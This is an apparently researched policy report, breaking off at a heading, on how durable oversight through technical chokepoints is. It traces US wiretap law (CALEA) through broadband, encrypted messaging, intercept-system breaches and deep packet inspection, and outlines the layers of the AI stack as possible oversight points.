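# How durable is oversight of AI through technical chokepoints?

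## What is a technical chokepoint?

Governments often oversee a technology at a technical chokepoint, a single place that nearly all of its users have to pass. Customs officers work this way at a port. Police in the United States did the same with the telephone. In 1968, according to the student paper *Wiretapping and the Digital Telephony Bill*, they tapped a line by attaching alligator clips to its wires and listening in.

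Engineers call that pair of copper wires the local loop. It ran from one customer's telephone to a switch in the local exchange, the building where the telephone company connected calls. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2006), in *Security Implications of Applying the Communications Assistance to Law Enforcement Act*, explain that police made the earliest taps on telephone poles and later moved them inside the exchange. There the tap split the circuit, so the call went on as usual while a copy ran down a second line to a room where officers could listen and record. Hurwitz (2017), in *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)*, notes that the people talking might hear only a slight drop in volume.

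The exchange was a good place to listen because every conversation on that telephone crossed those two wires, and because one company ran the building. A technical chokepoint is a place in a technical system that most activity must pass through and few parties control, so a regulator can watch, measure or block activity there. But engineers rebuild technical systems all the time, seldom with the regulator in mind. People have long asked how long oversight survives such rebuilding in telephones, computers and encryption, and the same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI).

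### What makes a chokepoint useful

How much a regulator can do at a technical chokepoint depends on four conditions: most of the activity has to pass through it, few parties run it, someone there can read or count what passes, and the operator can refuse to let it through. The telephone exchange of the 1960s met all four. Calls had no other way into the house, one company owned the building, any earphone could turn the signal on the wire back into speech, and the company could disconnect the line.

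Until an antitrust settlement broke up AT&T's national telephone system in 1984, AT&T set the technical standards and either built or approved the equipment, so a wiretapping method that worked in one state would work in another. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, judged that the industry after the breakup was technically able to keep wiretaps working. It expected any serious trouble to come from having to deal with a large and growing number of companies.

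Oversight through a chokepoint can still work when several companies operate it. In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, notes that the three main American mobile networks together receive thousands of law enforcement requests a day and answer them through dedicated service centres. Three is still a small number, however, and Lawrence credits the result to detailed legislation and years of spending by companies and government.

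The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, offer a general account of why chokepoints form even when, like the exchange, they weren't built for the police. They describe a network as nodes (a bank, a computer, an exchange) joined by ties. A newcomer tends to connect to a node that already has many ties, because the other users are there, and operators save money by routing traffic through a central hub. As a result, a few hubs end up with most of the connections. Businesses create these hubs for profit, and states later find them useful.

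Scholars disagree about whether hubs last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out over time as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman disagree, arguing that hubs reinforce themselves because a challenger has to persuade a great many users to move at once. But they claim this only for the short to medium term, and their mechanism explains why users stay with a hub inside a given network. It explains less about what happens when a different kind of network replaces the old one.

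### Seeing, measuring and blocking

A regulator can do three jobs at a chokepoint: seeing, measuring and blocking. A change in technology can end one of these jobs without ending the others. On a telephone line, an officer who taps the line and hears the conversation is seeing. A pen register, which records the numbers a caller dials but not the conversation, is measuring. Cutting off the line is blocking. If the callers start to scramble their speech, the officer hears only noise, but the pen register still works and the phone company can still cut the line.

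Farrell and Newman make a similar distinction in international politics. When a state uses its control of a hub to gather information, they call it a "panopticon effect", and when it shuts others out, a "chokepoint effect". They use "chokepoint" only for blocking and have no separate name for measuring, whereas this report uses the word for all three jobs. SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, has been used in both ways. According to the national-security law site Lawfare, the United States drew intelligence from SWIFT after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to find organisations that funded terrorist groups, and in 2012 it and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks.

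On the internet, by contrast, Farrell and Newman find that the United States can monitor other states but not block their access. American law lets the government require the large internet companies to hand over information, but the country has no domestic institutions that would let it order those companies to shut another state out. So a place can satisfy every technical condition and still be only half useful if the regulator lacks the legal power to block access there.

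### Layers, and the end-to-end principle

Engineers build most technical services in layers, which together are called the technology stack. Each layer uses the one beneath it through a fixed interface, regardless of how the lower layer works internally. An email program, for example, sends a message the same way whether copper, glass fibre or radio carries it. Layering matters for oversight because a regulator usually works at one layer, while engineers can move a function to another, and customers may not notice the change.

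*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes the best-known argument about where functions belong in a system. Its main example is sending a file from computer A to computer B undamaged. The network could check each piece of data at each step, but those checks would miss damage that happens on A's disk, in B's memory, or through a software mistake at either end. The programs at the two ends therefore need to do the checking. A keeps a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. B writes the file to its own disk, reads it back, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. A sends the file again if the two numbers differ; otherwise the transfer is complete. Once the programs do this, a more reliable network saves some repeat attempts but doesn't make the result any more correct.

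Saltzer and colleagues had seen the opposite assumption fail at MIT. A network there checked data on every hop between gateways, the machines that link local networks, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. The swaps corrupted part of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair their files by hand from old printed listings.

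The same reasoning places encryption at the ends. If the network encrypts messages, users must trust it with the keys. Each message is also unencrypted as it enters the receiving computer, and the receiving program must still verify who sent it. Programs that do their own encryption avoid these problems. The paper's argument is based on reliability and cost, not policing, but it means that an overseer in the middle of the network has no key and can't read the messages.

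IETF's *The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End*, from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, traces how an argument about file transfers grew into a general principle among engineers that the network should move data and leave everything else to the "fringes". The RFC Editor's *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, an earlier statement of the community's beliefs, puts the system's intelligence "end to end rather than hidden in the network". The telephone system had the reverse design, which Bellovin and colleagues call smart in the centre and dumb at the edges, with cheap handsets and costly switches. That design made the centre a good place for a wiretap.

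In practice, the internet has always had intermediaries. By 2000 David Clark, who co-wrote the 1984 paper, was warning with Marjory Blumenthal that commercial demands could undermine the design (*Rethinking the design of the Internet*, 2000). The legal scholar Yoo (2010) calls the internet without gatekeepers "more myth than reality" and thinks the real question is which company will be the intermediary. *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, however, describes how peer-to-peer software, which lets users' computers exchange files directly, often left no central website for anyone to blame or shut down. These accounts are compatible because engineers can remove an intermediary at one layer while another grows at the next. Regulators tend to turn to the new intermediary. *Internet Points of Control* describes how they shifted their attention from the people who publish or receive illegal material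 to the internet providers near the recipients. A Pennsylvania law, for instance, let the state's attorney general seek court orders requiring providers to block certain sites.

### Five ways a chokepoint fails

The five names below are working categories for comparing the cases that follow, not an established taxonomy. A single change in technology can bring about several of them at once.

- Bypass: activity moves to a route that does not pass the chokepoint. Drivers take a side road around a toll booth.
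- Loss of visibility: activity still passes, but the overseer can no longer read it. A postal worker handles a sealed envelope and learns only its size and weight.
- Proxy drift: the quantity a rule measures stops tracking the thing the rule is about. A ferry charges by length because long vehicles used to be the heavy ones, and then small cars put on weight.
- Substitution: others build their own version of the controlled item, so control over the original matters less. A baker guards a recipe until the shop across the road works out a loaf just as good.
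- Compromise: an outsider takes over the access point and uses it against the people it should protect. A burglar steals the caretaker's master key.

Call forwarding was an early way to bypass a wiretap on a copper line. When a customer turned it on, the switch sent incoming calls straight to another number, so they never reached the local loop where the officer was listening. This was one of the complaints behind the 1994 wiretap law, in which Congress required telephone companies to build police access into their networks.

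Built-in access can be compromised. The Office of Technology Assessment listed ways an intruder or a dishonest employee might abuse it, including starting a tap without authority, diverting its output and finding out who was under surveillance. In 1995 the office had no empirical evidence that the new requirements would make the network more vulnerable, and called the matter uncertain. Encryption is the standard case of substitution. The United States restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and freely shared software, and the government had dismantled most of the controls by 2000, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts.

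Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others. An officer who hears scrambled noise knows at once that something has changed. If a call is forwarded, the officer hears only a quiet line, which would be just as quiet if the suspect made no calls. Proxy drift is probably the hardest to notice, because the measurements keep arriving and remain accurate even though they no longer indicate what they did when the rule was written.

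### The AI stack

An AI service also has layers. The bottom layer is chips, mainly graphics processors, which manufacturers first designed to draw images but which turned out to suit AI. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, large buildings with a heavy supply of electricity. The processing power the chips provide is called compute.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the use of compute into two phases, development and deployment. The most expensive step of development is training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, images or other data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic. In deployment, the developer or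 somebody else puts the finished model to use, often in many copies at once. Running the model to get an output is called inference.

A model's provider can either keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an interface called an API, or publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model. Applications such as chatbots are built on these models. An agent is an application in which the model also takes actions, such as searching websites, running programs or making payments.

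When a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to pay an invoice, the request passes from the application through the API to a data centre, where chips run the model. The model's output then goes to the bank's system as an instruction, perhaps through an agent protocol, a shared technical standard for such connections. A government could try to oversee the payment at several of these points, or it could have acted months earlier, when the developer bought the chips or trained the model.

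Four of these points have drawn particular interest for overseeing AI. The first is the supply of chips, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens to uranium as an input that is hard to produce and that governments might be able to regulate. Sastry and colleagues add that hardware, unlike data or software, is a physical thing that a seller can withhold. The second is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model. The third is the companies that serve models. Cloud firms that rent out computers for training also handle inference, and *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that duties to check customers' identities and keep records could in principle extend to both. The fourth is agent protocols, which are the newest and least developed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scored how far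 existing AI rules reach each layer, from 0 for no provision to 3 for a specific and enforceable duty, and the layer where agents act averaged 0.8.

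## What happened to telephone wiretap law when calls moved to the internet?

In 1994 the US Congress kept wiretaps working by requiring telephone companies to build police access into their digital networks. This worked well for telephone calls, but much less well once people moved their conversations to apps that encrypt messages on the phone itself. Carriers still transport those messages but can't read them, and the 1994 law doesn't require carriers to decrypt them.

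### Why the copper tap stopped working

The old wiretap worked because one pair of wires carried all of a customer's calls and nobody else's. By the late 1980s, as Hurwitz recounts, most long-distance circuits and most circuits between exchanges were digital, and only the last stretch to the customer's home was still analogue. The copper pair was therefore often still there, but the switch at the end of it was now a computer.

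A computerised switch could handle a call in ways that an officer listening on the line would miss. With speed dialling, a customer pressed a key or two and the switch looked up the full number, so a pen register on the line recorded only the short code. Customers could also program the exchange to forward their calls at certain hours or on certain days. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that a telephone number had once identified a person at a fixed place, but might now only start a call that was then routed elsewhere. Mobile phones had no local loop, so police had to tap them at the mobile company's switch, and a moving caller could pass to another company's network mid-call.

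The FBI informally surveyed police forces in early 1994 and found 91 cases in which technology had hindered a court-approved tap or pen register. When sceptics questioned the figure, the FBI asked again and raised the count to 183. *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), from the House Judiciary Committee, attributes the largest group, 54 cases, to mobile switches with too few ports for all the taps that police wanted to run at once. In another 33, officers couldn't capture the dialled digits and the sound at the same time. Speed dialling, voice dialling and call waiting together accounted for 20 cases, voice mail for 12 and call forwarding for 10.

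The FBI gave Congress the details in confidence, so outsiders could not check them. But there was some independent support from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. It had interviewed telephone companies and switch makers in 1992 and concluded that police did have technical problems with call forwarding, optical fibre and an early type of digital line. It also found that the FBI had not properly defined what it needed. Mobile companies could already tap calls, but they lacked the ports to tap enough of them at once. This shortage matters for what came next because money could solve it.

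In 1970 a federal appeals court held that telephone companies had no duty to help with wiretaps, and within two months Congress imposed one. But no court had ever decided whether a company also had to design its network to make that help possible. When a single local monopoly ran the exchange, the police and the company had settled such problems between themselves.

### What Congress required in 1994

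Congress settled the question in October 1994 with the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), usually called CALEA. It created no new power to wiretap, and police still needed a court order or other legal authority. It told telecommunications carriers what their networks had to be able to do when an order arrived:

1. pick out the target's communications from everybody else's, and let the government intercept them as they happen;
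2. pick out the numbers or signals that show where a call comes from and where it goes, if the carrier can reasonably obtain them;
3. send both to the police at a place away from the carrier's premises;
4. do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other customers and the secrecy of the tap.

When a customer moved out of a mobile carrier's reach and the call passed to another provider, the first carrier only had to tell police which provider had picked it up. The House committee said it was not promising police "one-stop shopping".

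Congress also wrote a safeguard into section 105 of the Act. A tap inside the exchange could start only with legal authority and the active involvement of a carrier employee, so the FBI could not switch one on remotely.

The Act left the engineering to the industry, so police could not demand a particular design or forbid a new feature. Industry bodies would consult the Attorney General and write technical standards, and a carrier that followed a published standard counted as complying with the law, under what lawyers call a safe harbour. Anyone who thought a standard inadequate, including a privacy group that thought it too intrusive, could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to set a better one. If no standard existed, a carrier could launch a new service but still had to meet the four requirements.

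Earlier drafts of the Act would have barred companies from offering any service that police could not tap. Under the final Act, a court could enforce the requirements only if police had no other reasonable way to make the interception and the carrier could reasonably comply using available technology. The House committee accepted that a company could therefore offer a service that nobody could reasonably make tappable.

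The other difficulty was old equipment. Congress authorised $500 million over four fiscal years to modify equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. If the Attorney General didn't pay to modify one of these switches, the law treated it as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves, and had four years before the main duties took effect. This was a sensible way to change a network full of expensive machines, because wiretap access would arrive as the old switches wore out, even if the public money ran short.

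### The two exemptions

Only telecommunications carriers had to design their networks for wiretaps. Congress exempted "information services", a broad category that covered storing, processing or providing information over a network and included electronic messaging. The House committee explained that earlier proposals had covered every provider of electronic communications, which meant "every business and institution in the country". It considered such broad coverage impractical, and unnecessary because police had always served most of their orders on telephone companies.

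The committee named internet service providers and online services such as Prodigy and America Online as examples of exempt services. It also listed the messaging software of the day, including Lotus Notes and Microsoft Mail, and called these products "examples and precursors" because it wanted the exemption to cover their successors. Exempt companies still had to cooperate with a wiretap order, but they didn't have to build anything in advance to make that easy.

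The committee thought it was giving up little, because it expected police to intercept internet communications at the carrier that connected the customer to the telephone network. This was reasonable in 1994, when most home users connected to the internet by modem and their emails travelled over the same telephone line as their calls.

Under the second exemption, a carrier had to decrypt a customer's communications only if it had supplied the encryption and held the information needed to undo it. The House committee added that carriers could offer encryption to which they kept no key. According to Hurwitz, Congress and the FBI dropped an early draft's limits on carriers' use of encryption because they believed a government encryption standard had already dealt with the problem. That standard, the basis of the Clipper chip, included a spare key for the authorities. The exemption stayed in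 the Act after the standard failed.

The two provisions set the limits of the law before most Americans had used the internet. Companies outside the Act did not have to make their services tappable, and companies covered by it could comply by handing over data that neither they nor the police could read. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, had told Congress that he wanted to preserve the status quo, neither expanding nor reducing police access. But Congress preserved it only for telephone companies, and their customers could switch to services the Act did not cover.

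### Stretching a telephone law to broadband

Within a decade, internet traffic and phone calls began to move off the telephone switches that Congress had regulated. Broadband connections over telephone lines (DSL) or television cable replaced dial-up modems, and new companies sold telephone service over the internet, known as VoIP. Neither had to pass through those switches, which makes this a case of what this report calls bypass.

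The FCC responded in 2005 with an order that extended CALEA to broadband companies that run their own facilities and to "interconnected" VoIP services, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006). Interconnected services can exchange calls with the ordinary telephone network. The order did not cover services that only let their own users talk to each other over the internet.

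The FCC extended the wiretap law to broadband providers by relying on a clause that Congress had included for new kinds of telephone company. The clause let the FCC treat a provider as a carrier if its service was "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and if doing so was in the public interest. The House committee had understood this to mean a service that replaced the local telephone for a substantial portion of the public within a state. The FCC read "portion" as a portion of what the telephone line had been used for, which included dialing into the internet. Because broadband now did that, the FCC reasoned, it had replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service, even in homes that kept a telephone for talking.

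CALEA's exemption for information services still seemed to cover internet providers by name. The FCC responded by dividing broadband into two parts. It applied CALEA to the part that carried data, which resembled a telephone line, and left email, web pages and anything else customers did with the connection exempt.

Universities, libraries and civil liberties groups challenged the FCC's order in court. Colleges feared that they would have to rebuild their campus networks, at an estimated cost of $7 billion. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the order was unnecessary because courts had authorized only eight internet wiretaps in 2005, down from twelve in each of 2003 and 2004, and police had reported no difficulty in carrying them out. The FCC also refused to reimburse carriers for the work, according to RCR Wireless' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*.

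In June 2006 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order by two votes to one. Judge David Sentelle found the FCC's reading reasonable, which was enough because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an agency that tried the same thing now could not count on deference.

Judge Harry Edwards dissented. He had accepted at the hearing that VoIP replaced telephone service, but he thought the broadband half of the order contradicted CALEA, and wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* (2006) reported that Senator Patrick Leahy, the law's main sponsor, agreed with Edwards. Leahy said the ruling went against Congress's intent, because Congress had written the law for the telephones of its day and not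 for the internet.

Edwards and Leahy seem to have the better case on the text, since the House committee had listed internet service providers among the exempt companies. The case is closer on the law's purpose, because the committee exempted those providers partly on the assumption that police could still tap the line underneath, and broadband had removed that line. But the order stood, and broadband and VoIP companies had to comply by 14 May 2007, according to K&L Gates' *D.C. Circuit Upholds Extension of CALEA to VoIP and Broadband Providers* (2006).

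### Why messaging apps stayed outside

The extension brought the wire back under the law. It did not help with what people were about to send over it.

When someone sends a message on WhatsApp or Signal, the app encrypts it on the sender's phone. The data crosses a mobile or broadband network, the app company's servers and a second network before the recipient's phone decrypts it. CALEA covers both networks, and either can hand over the data if a court orders it to. But the network companies did not supply the encryption and hold no key, so under the 1994 exemption they meet their obligation by handing over the data still encrypted.

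The app company does supply the encryption. However, CALEA defines electronic messaging as software that lets people share information between devices they control. That definition fairly describes WhatsApp and puts it among the exempt information services. The FCC might have argued that the replacement clause applied again, since people plainly use these apps in place of telephone calls. But even if the FCC had won that argument, the encryption exemption would have protected a company that keeps no key. Congress would have to change both exemptions to reach the content of these messages.

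So the chokepoint at the carrier failed in a second way, because the carrier could no longer see what passed through it. Its records also became less useful, since they show a phone connecting to the app's servers and not to the person at the other end. Police can ask the app company who contacted whom, but some companies keep very little. When a grand jury demanded records from Signal's developers in 2016, they could produce only the dates an account was created and last connected.

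### Is the FBI "going dark"?

The FBI calls this problem "going dark". Its general counsel, Valerie Caproni, raised it with Congress in 2011, and its director, James Comey, began campaigning about it in 2014. For some years the bureau could offer little evidence of the problem. When asked about this at a debate in 2015, Amy Hess, the FBI's head of science and technology, said "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015).

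The one official count comes from the courts' annual wiretap report, which Congress has required since 2000 to include how often police encountered encryption and whether it stopped them from reading what they had intercepted. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2000* recorded encryption in 22 taps, and police got the plain text every time. Its *Wiretap Report 2015* (2016) recorded encryption in only 13 of 4,148 taps. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used that figure against the Obama administration, and this was a fair point given the numbers then available.

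Encryption became much more common in state wiretaps in the late 2010s. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported that state police encountered it in seven taps in 2015, 57 in 2016 and 343 in 2019. In 2020, according to the same office, state and federal police together reported 398 encrypted taps and deciphered only 15. The table adds state and federal figures together. Its totals for 2019 and 2020 are the ones first published, as given in Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping*.

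| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Taps that met encryption | Of these, not deciphered | Share of all taps that met encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 | 2% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 14% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 17% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 26% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 30% |

The number of encrypted taps fell between the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* and its *Wiretap Report 2025*, but the total number of taps fell faster. The true share of taps that were encrypted is probably higher than 30 per cent. Prosecutors supply the information about encryption, and in 2025 they had filed no report for 329 of the taps. The count also misses every case in which police didn't seek a wiretap because they knew the suspect used an encrypted app. On the other hand, the courts count taps, not messages,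 so a mobile phone tap counted as encrypted may still pick up plenty of ordinary calls along with the unreadable app traffic.

Wiretaps fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2025, but the reports don't establish that encryption was the cause. Most of the fall was in drug cases, and for the latest year the Administrative Office points to other causes. It said the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog in 2024, and homeland security investigators had lost staff and changed priorities. Wiretaps were also still useful, and arrests from them rose by 3 per cent in 2025, to 5,633. U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) notes that these figures exclude foreign-intelligence surveillance, such as that of spies or foreign terrorist groups.

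Critics of the FBI also make a broader argument that does not depend on the wiretap count. In *'Going Dark' Versus a 'Golden Age for Surveillance'* (2011), Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad conceded that encryption kept some content from the police. But they argued that a mobile phone reveals where its owner has been, call and message records reveal the owner's associates, and companies hold databases about nearly everything else. They thought an investigator would obviously prefer the powers and data of 2011 to those of the early 1990s. Investigators have gained other sources since then. Many people copy their messages to cloud backups that the provider can open, and police forces can buy tools that extract the contents of a seized phone, often including years of old messages.

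The two sides are partly measuring different things. Swire and Ahmad count everything the police can get, and on that basis it is hard to argue with them. The FBI is talking about one ability it has lost, which is listening secretly while people plan a crime. Location data won't reveal what two suspects said to each other. Seizing a phone will, but the suspect then knows the police are interested. The change has probably been a net gain for investigators reconstructing a murder, but it may not have been for those trying to prevent one.

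In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had overstated the number of locked phones it could not open. It had been telling Congress and the public that there were nearly 7,800, but The Washington Post reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

### From the carrier to the phone and the cloud

Carriers could no longer provide much that governments could read, so governments turned to the companies that make the phones and store the backups. In 2016 a court in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. Apple argued, among other things, that Congress had already settled the matter in CALEA. Hurwitz calls that reading "unequivocally wrong", because CALEA covers carriers and communications in transit and barely addresses data on a customer's own device. The FBI dropped the case after finding another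 company that could unlock the phone, and no court settled the point.

Britain has gone further. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can secretly order a communications company to maintain the technical ability to hand over data. In January 2025 the Home Office served such an order on Apple. According to press reports, the order applied to users worldwide and covered Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a customer's cloud backups so that Apple cannot open them. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain the next month and challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported a second order, limited to British users.

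The dispute also weakens one reply to the FBI, that cloud backups made up for unreadable messages. They did so only while the cloud company held a key, and Apple had begun to let customers take that key away. Like the telephone tap, a source of evidence that depends on a product's design can disappear when the company changes the design.

The European Union has so far issued more plans than orders. In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap for police access to data, proposing to improve cross-border interception by 2027 and to give Europol, the EU's police agency, better decryption tools from 2030. The Commission also promised a technology roadmap in 2026 to look for ways to access encrypted data without weakening security. Many cryptographers doubt that this is possible, because a company that can open a message for the police can also be tricked or forced into opening it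 for someone else.

### When intruders got into the wiretap systems

The first clear evidence that built-in police access could make a telephone network less safe came from Greece, ten years after the Office of Technology Assessment had called the matter uncertain. In early 2005 Vodafone Greece discovered that intruders had been tapping about 100 mobile phones on its network since before the Athens Olympics of August 2004. The phones belonged to Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, senior ministers, and other officials and activists. The intruders had misused an interception function that the manufacturer had built into the exchanges for the police. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in 2006, and in 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy in Athens.

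A second, much larger case emerged in autumn 2024, when American newspapers revealed that Chinese government hackers, whom Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the biggest US carriers. According to an early press account quoted in *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025), the carriers included AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and the hackers had got into the systems these companies use to answer law enforcement requests. The hackers also obtained sensitive information from senior members of both the Trump and Harris presidential campaigns, according to *Cybersecurity Expert Warns of Government Vulnerabilities Following Salt Typhoon Attack* (2025). Susan Landau, the expert in the title, traces the breach directly to CALEA and says that requiring a wiretap capability in every switch "sounds sort of crazy if you're thinking security".

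How much of the damage CALEA caused is less certain. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had taken customers' call records, the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and some information that carriers had gathered under court orders. The court-ordered information came from the wiretap systems, but the call records could have been stolen without them, because carriers would keep those records for their own purposes even without any law.

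In December 2024 CISA told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, because the carriers' networks were no longer safe enough for government conversations. The advice was awkward for the FBI's long campaign, since a government agency was now recommending the technology that had made wiretaps unreadable.

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that section 105, the provision about carrier employees switching on taps, also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It proposed further cybersecurity rules as well. The ruling was another ambitious reading of the 1994 text, which covers only how a tap within a carrier's "switching premises" may begin.

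That April the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who had co-written the 2006 warning about extending CALEA to the internet, told a House committee that the wiretap requirements had barely changed in thirty years, while the networks had become computer systems that people could break into like any others. He called something like Salt Typhoon "inevitable". Blaze wanted Congress to require continuing security tests of the wiretap systems and, in a passage Muffett quotes, that the capability be switched off by default wherever no tap is running.

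In November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC voted 2–1 to withdraw the January ruling and the proposed rules. The majority said the earlier commission had misread section 105 and that carriers had since agreed to strengthen their security voluntarily.

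## Why did deep packet inspection lose sight of internet traffic?

Deep packet inspection (DPI) reads the content of internet packets in transit, not only their addresses, and it can cover everybody on a network, whereas CALEA gave police access to one customer's line at a time. Internet providers, advertisers and governments used DPI in the 2000s, because most web traffic was unencrypted. By about 2020 websites had encrypted nearly all of that traffic, and equipment in the middle of the network could no longer read the pages people visited. The equipment could still block pages, though, and China and Russia have kept a good deal of control by blocking.

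### How an inspection box works

A computer sends data over the internet in packets, usually of no more than about 1,500 bytes each. Each packet has a header, which gives the addresses of the sending and receiving machines, and a payload, which holds a piece of the web page, email or film. Routers need only the header to pass a packet along.

An inspection box reads the payload as well. It first groups the packets that belong to one connection and puts them in order, because a word may be split between two packets. Then it compares the contents with a list of signatures, which are patterns of bytes typical of a particular program, virus or banned phrase. BitTorrent, a popular file-sharing program, was easy to spot because its opening message contained the words "BitTorrent protocol". When a signature matches, the box follows the operator's rule, which may be to record, slow or cut off the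 connection. A single machine could therefore see, measure and block traffic, which are the three jobs of a chokepoint.

### What operators used it for

In 2007 customers of Comcast, a large American cable company, noticed that their BitTorrent transfers kept breaking off. Comcast's equipment was detecting the transfers and ending them by sending each of the two computers a forged packet that appeared to come from the other. Two campaign groups, Free Press and Public Knowledge, complained to the FCC that Comcast was "secretly degrading" file sharing (case title, FCC *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2008).

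The FCC voted 3–2 to order Comcast to stop, but did not fine it. According to PBS's *FCC Rules Comcast Violated Internet Access Policy* (2008), Comcast replied that it had only delayed the traffic, and that the FCC's open-internet principles were not enforceable rules. Comcast also said it was managing congestion, but the FCC rejected this because the equipment interfered with BitTorrent at quiet times and in uncongested neighbourhoods, and left heavy users of other programs alone. But the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC had no authority to issue the order, in an opinion that Justia's *Comcast Corporation v. FCC* dates to 6 April 2010. By then Comcast had switched to slowing its heaviest users whatever program they ran, which it could do by counting packets without reading them.

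Advertisers wanted the contents of internet traffic, but law and public anger ended two schemes that used them for advertising several years before encryption would have. The British company Phorm built equipment that read the pages and search terms passing through an internet provider and used them to choose adverts for each customer. BT tested it on thousands of customers in 2006 and 2007 without telling them. The European Commission began legal proceedings against Britain in 2009 for failing to protect the confidentiality of communications, and BT dropped Phorm that summer. In the United States, NebuAd sold a similar system until members of Congress objected and its largest prospective partner, Charter, withdrew in 2008.

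Governments used the same methods. China's national filter searched web traffic for banned words and used forged packets to break connections, much as Comcast did. In 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed that the company was sending copies of internet traffic to a locked room in San Francisco, where the National Security Agency (NSA) had equipment to analyse it.

### What each change in protocol hid

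Suppose somebody opened a page about HIV testing on a health website in 2010. Their computer first looked up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. It then connected to that address and requested the page. All of this was sent in plain text, so the internet provider could read the name of the site, the request and the page itself.

HTTPS, the secure form of the web's basic protocol, encrypts the request and the page. It uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), in which the browser and the website agree on encryption keys in an opening exchange called the handshake. Once the health site used HTTPS, the provider could tell that the customer had visited the site, but not which page. The provider could still read the site's name in the DNS lookup, in the browser's first handshake message (the "client hello"), and in the certificate that the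 site sent back to prove its identity.

Engineers then removed the name from these places one at a time. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, encrypts the certificate, and encrypted DNS hides the lookup. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). The website's hosting company publishes an encryption key in the DNS. The browser uses this key to encrypt the real client hello, then puts the encrypted message inside an outer client hello that names only the hosting company. The company's server decrypts the inner message and completes the connection to the right site.

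| Change | Standard | What it hides from the network | Where the site's name still appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 1990s | Pages, search terms, passwords | DNS lookup, client hello, certificate |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | The certificate | DNS lookup, client hello |
| Encrypted DNS | 2016–2018 | The lookup | Client hello |
| Encrypted Client Hello | 2026 | The name in the client hello | Nowhere in plain text, if all four are in use |

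Network operators can still see the numerical addresses at both ends, the timing of the packets and the amount of data. Rescorla and colleagues note that ECH hides which site a browser is contacting, but not which company hosts it. ECH therefore does little to hide a site that has its own numerical address. Timing and volume also reveal the type of activity, since a video call sends a steady stream of data in both directions, while a streamed film sends data mostly in one direction.

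The ability to read internet traffic has moved from the chokepoint at the internet provider to other companies further along the route. A DNS service that receives encrypted lookups has to decrypt them to answer. Many hosting companies also decrypt the pages they deliver, and an AI company can read what its customers type into its chatbot, although their internet providers can't.

### Why encryption spread so quickly

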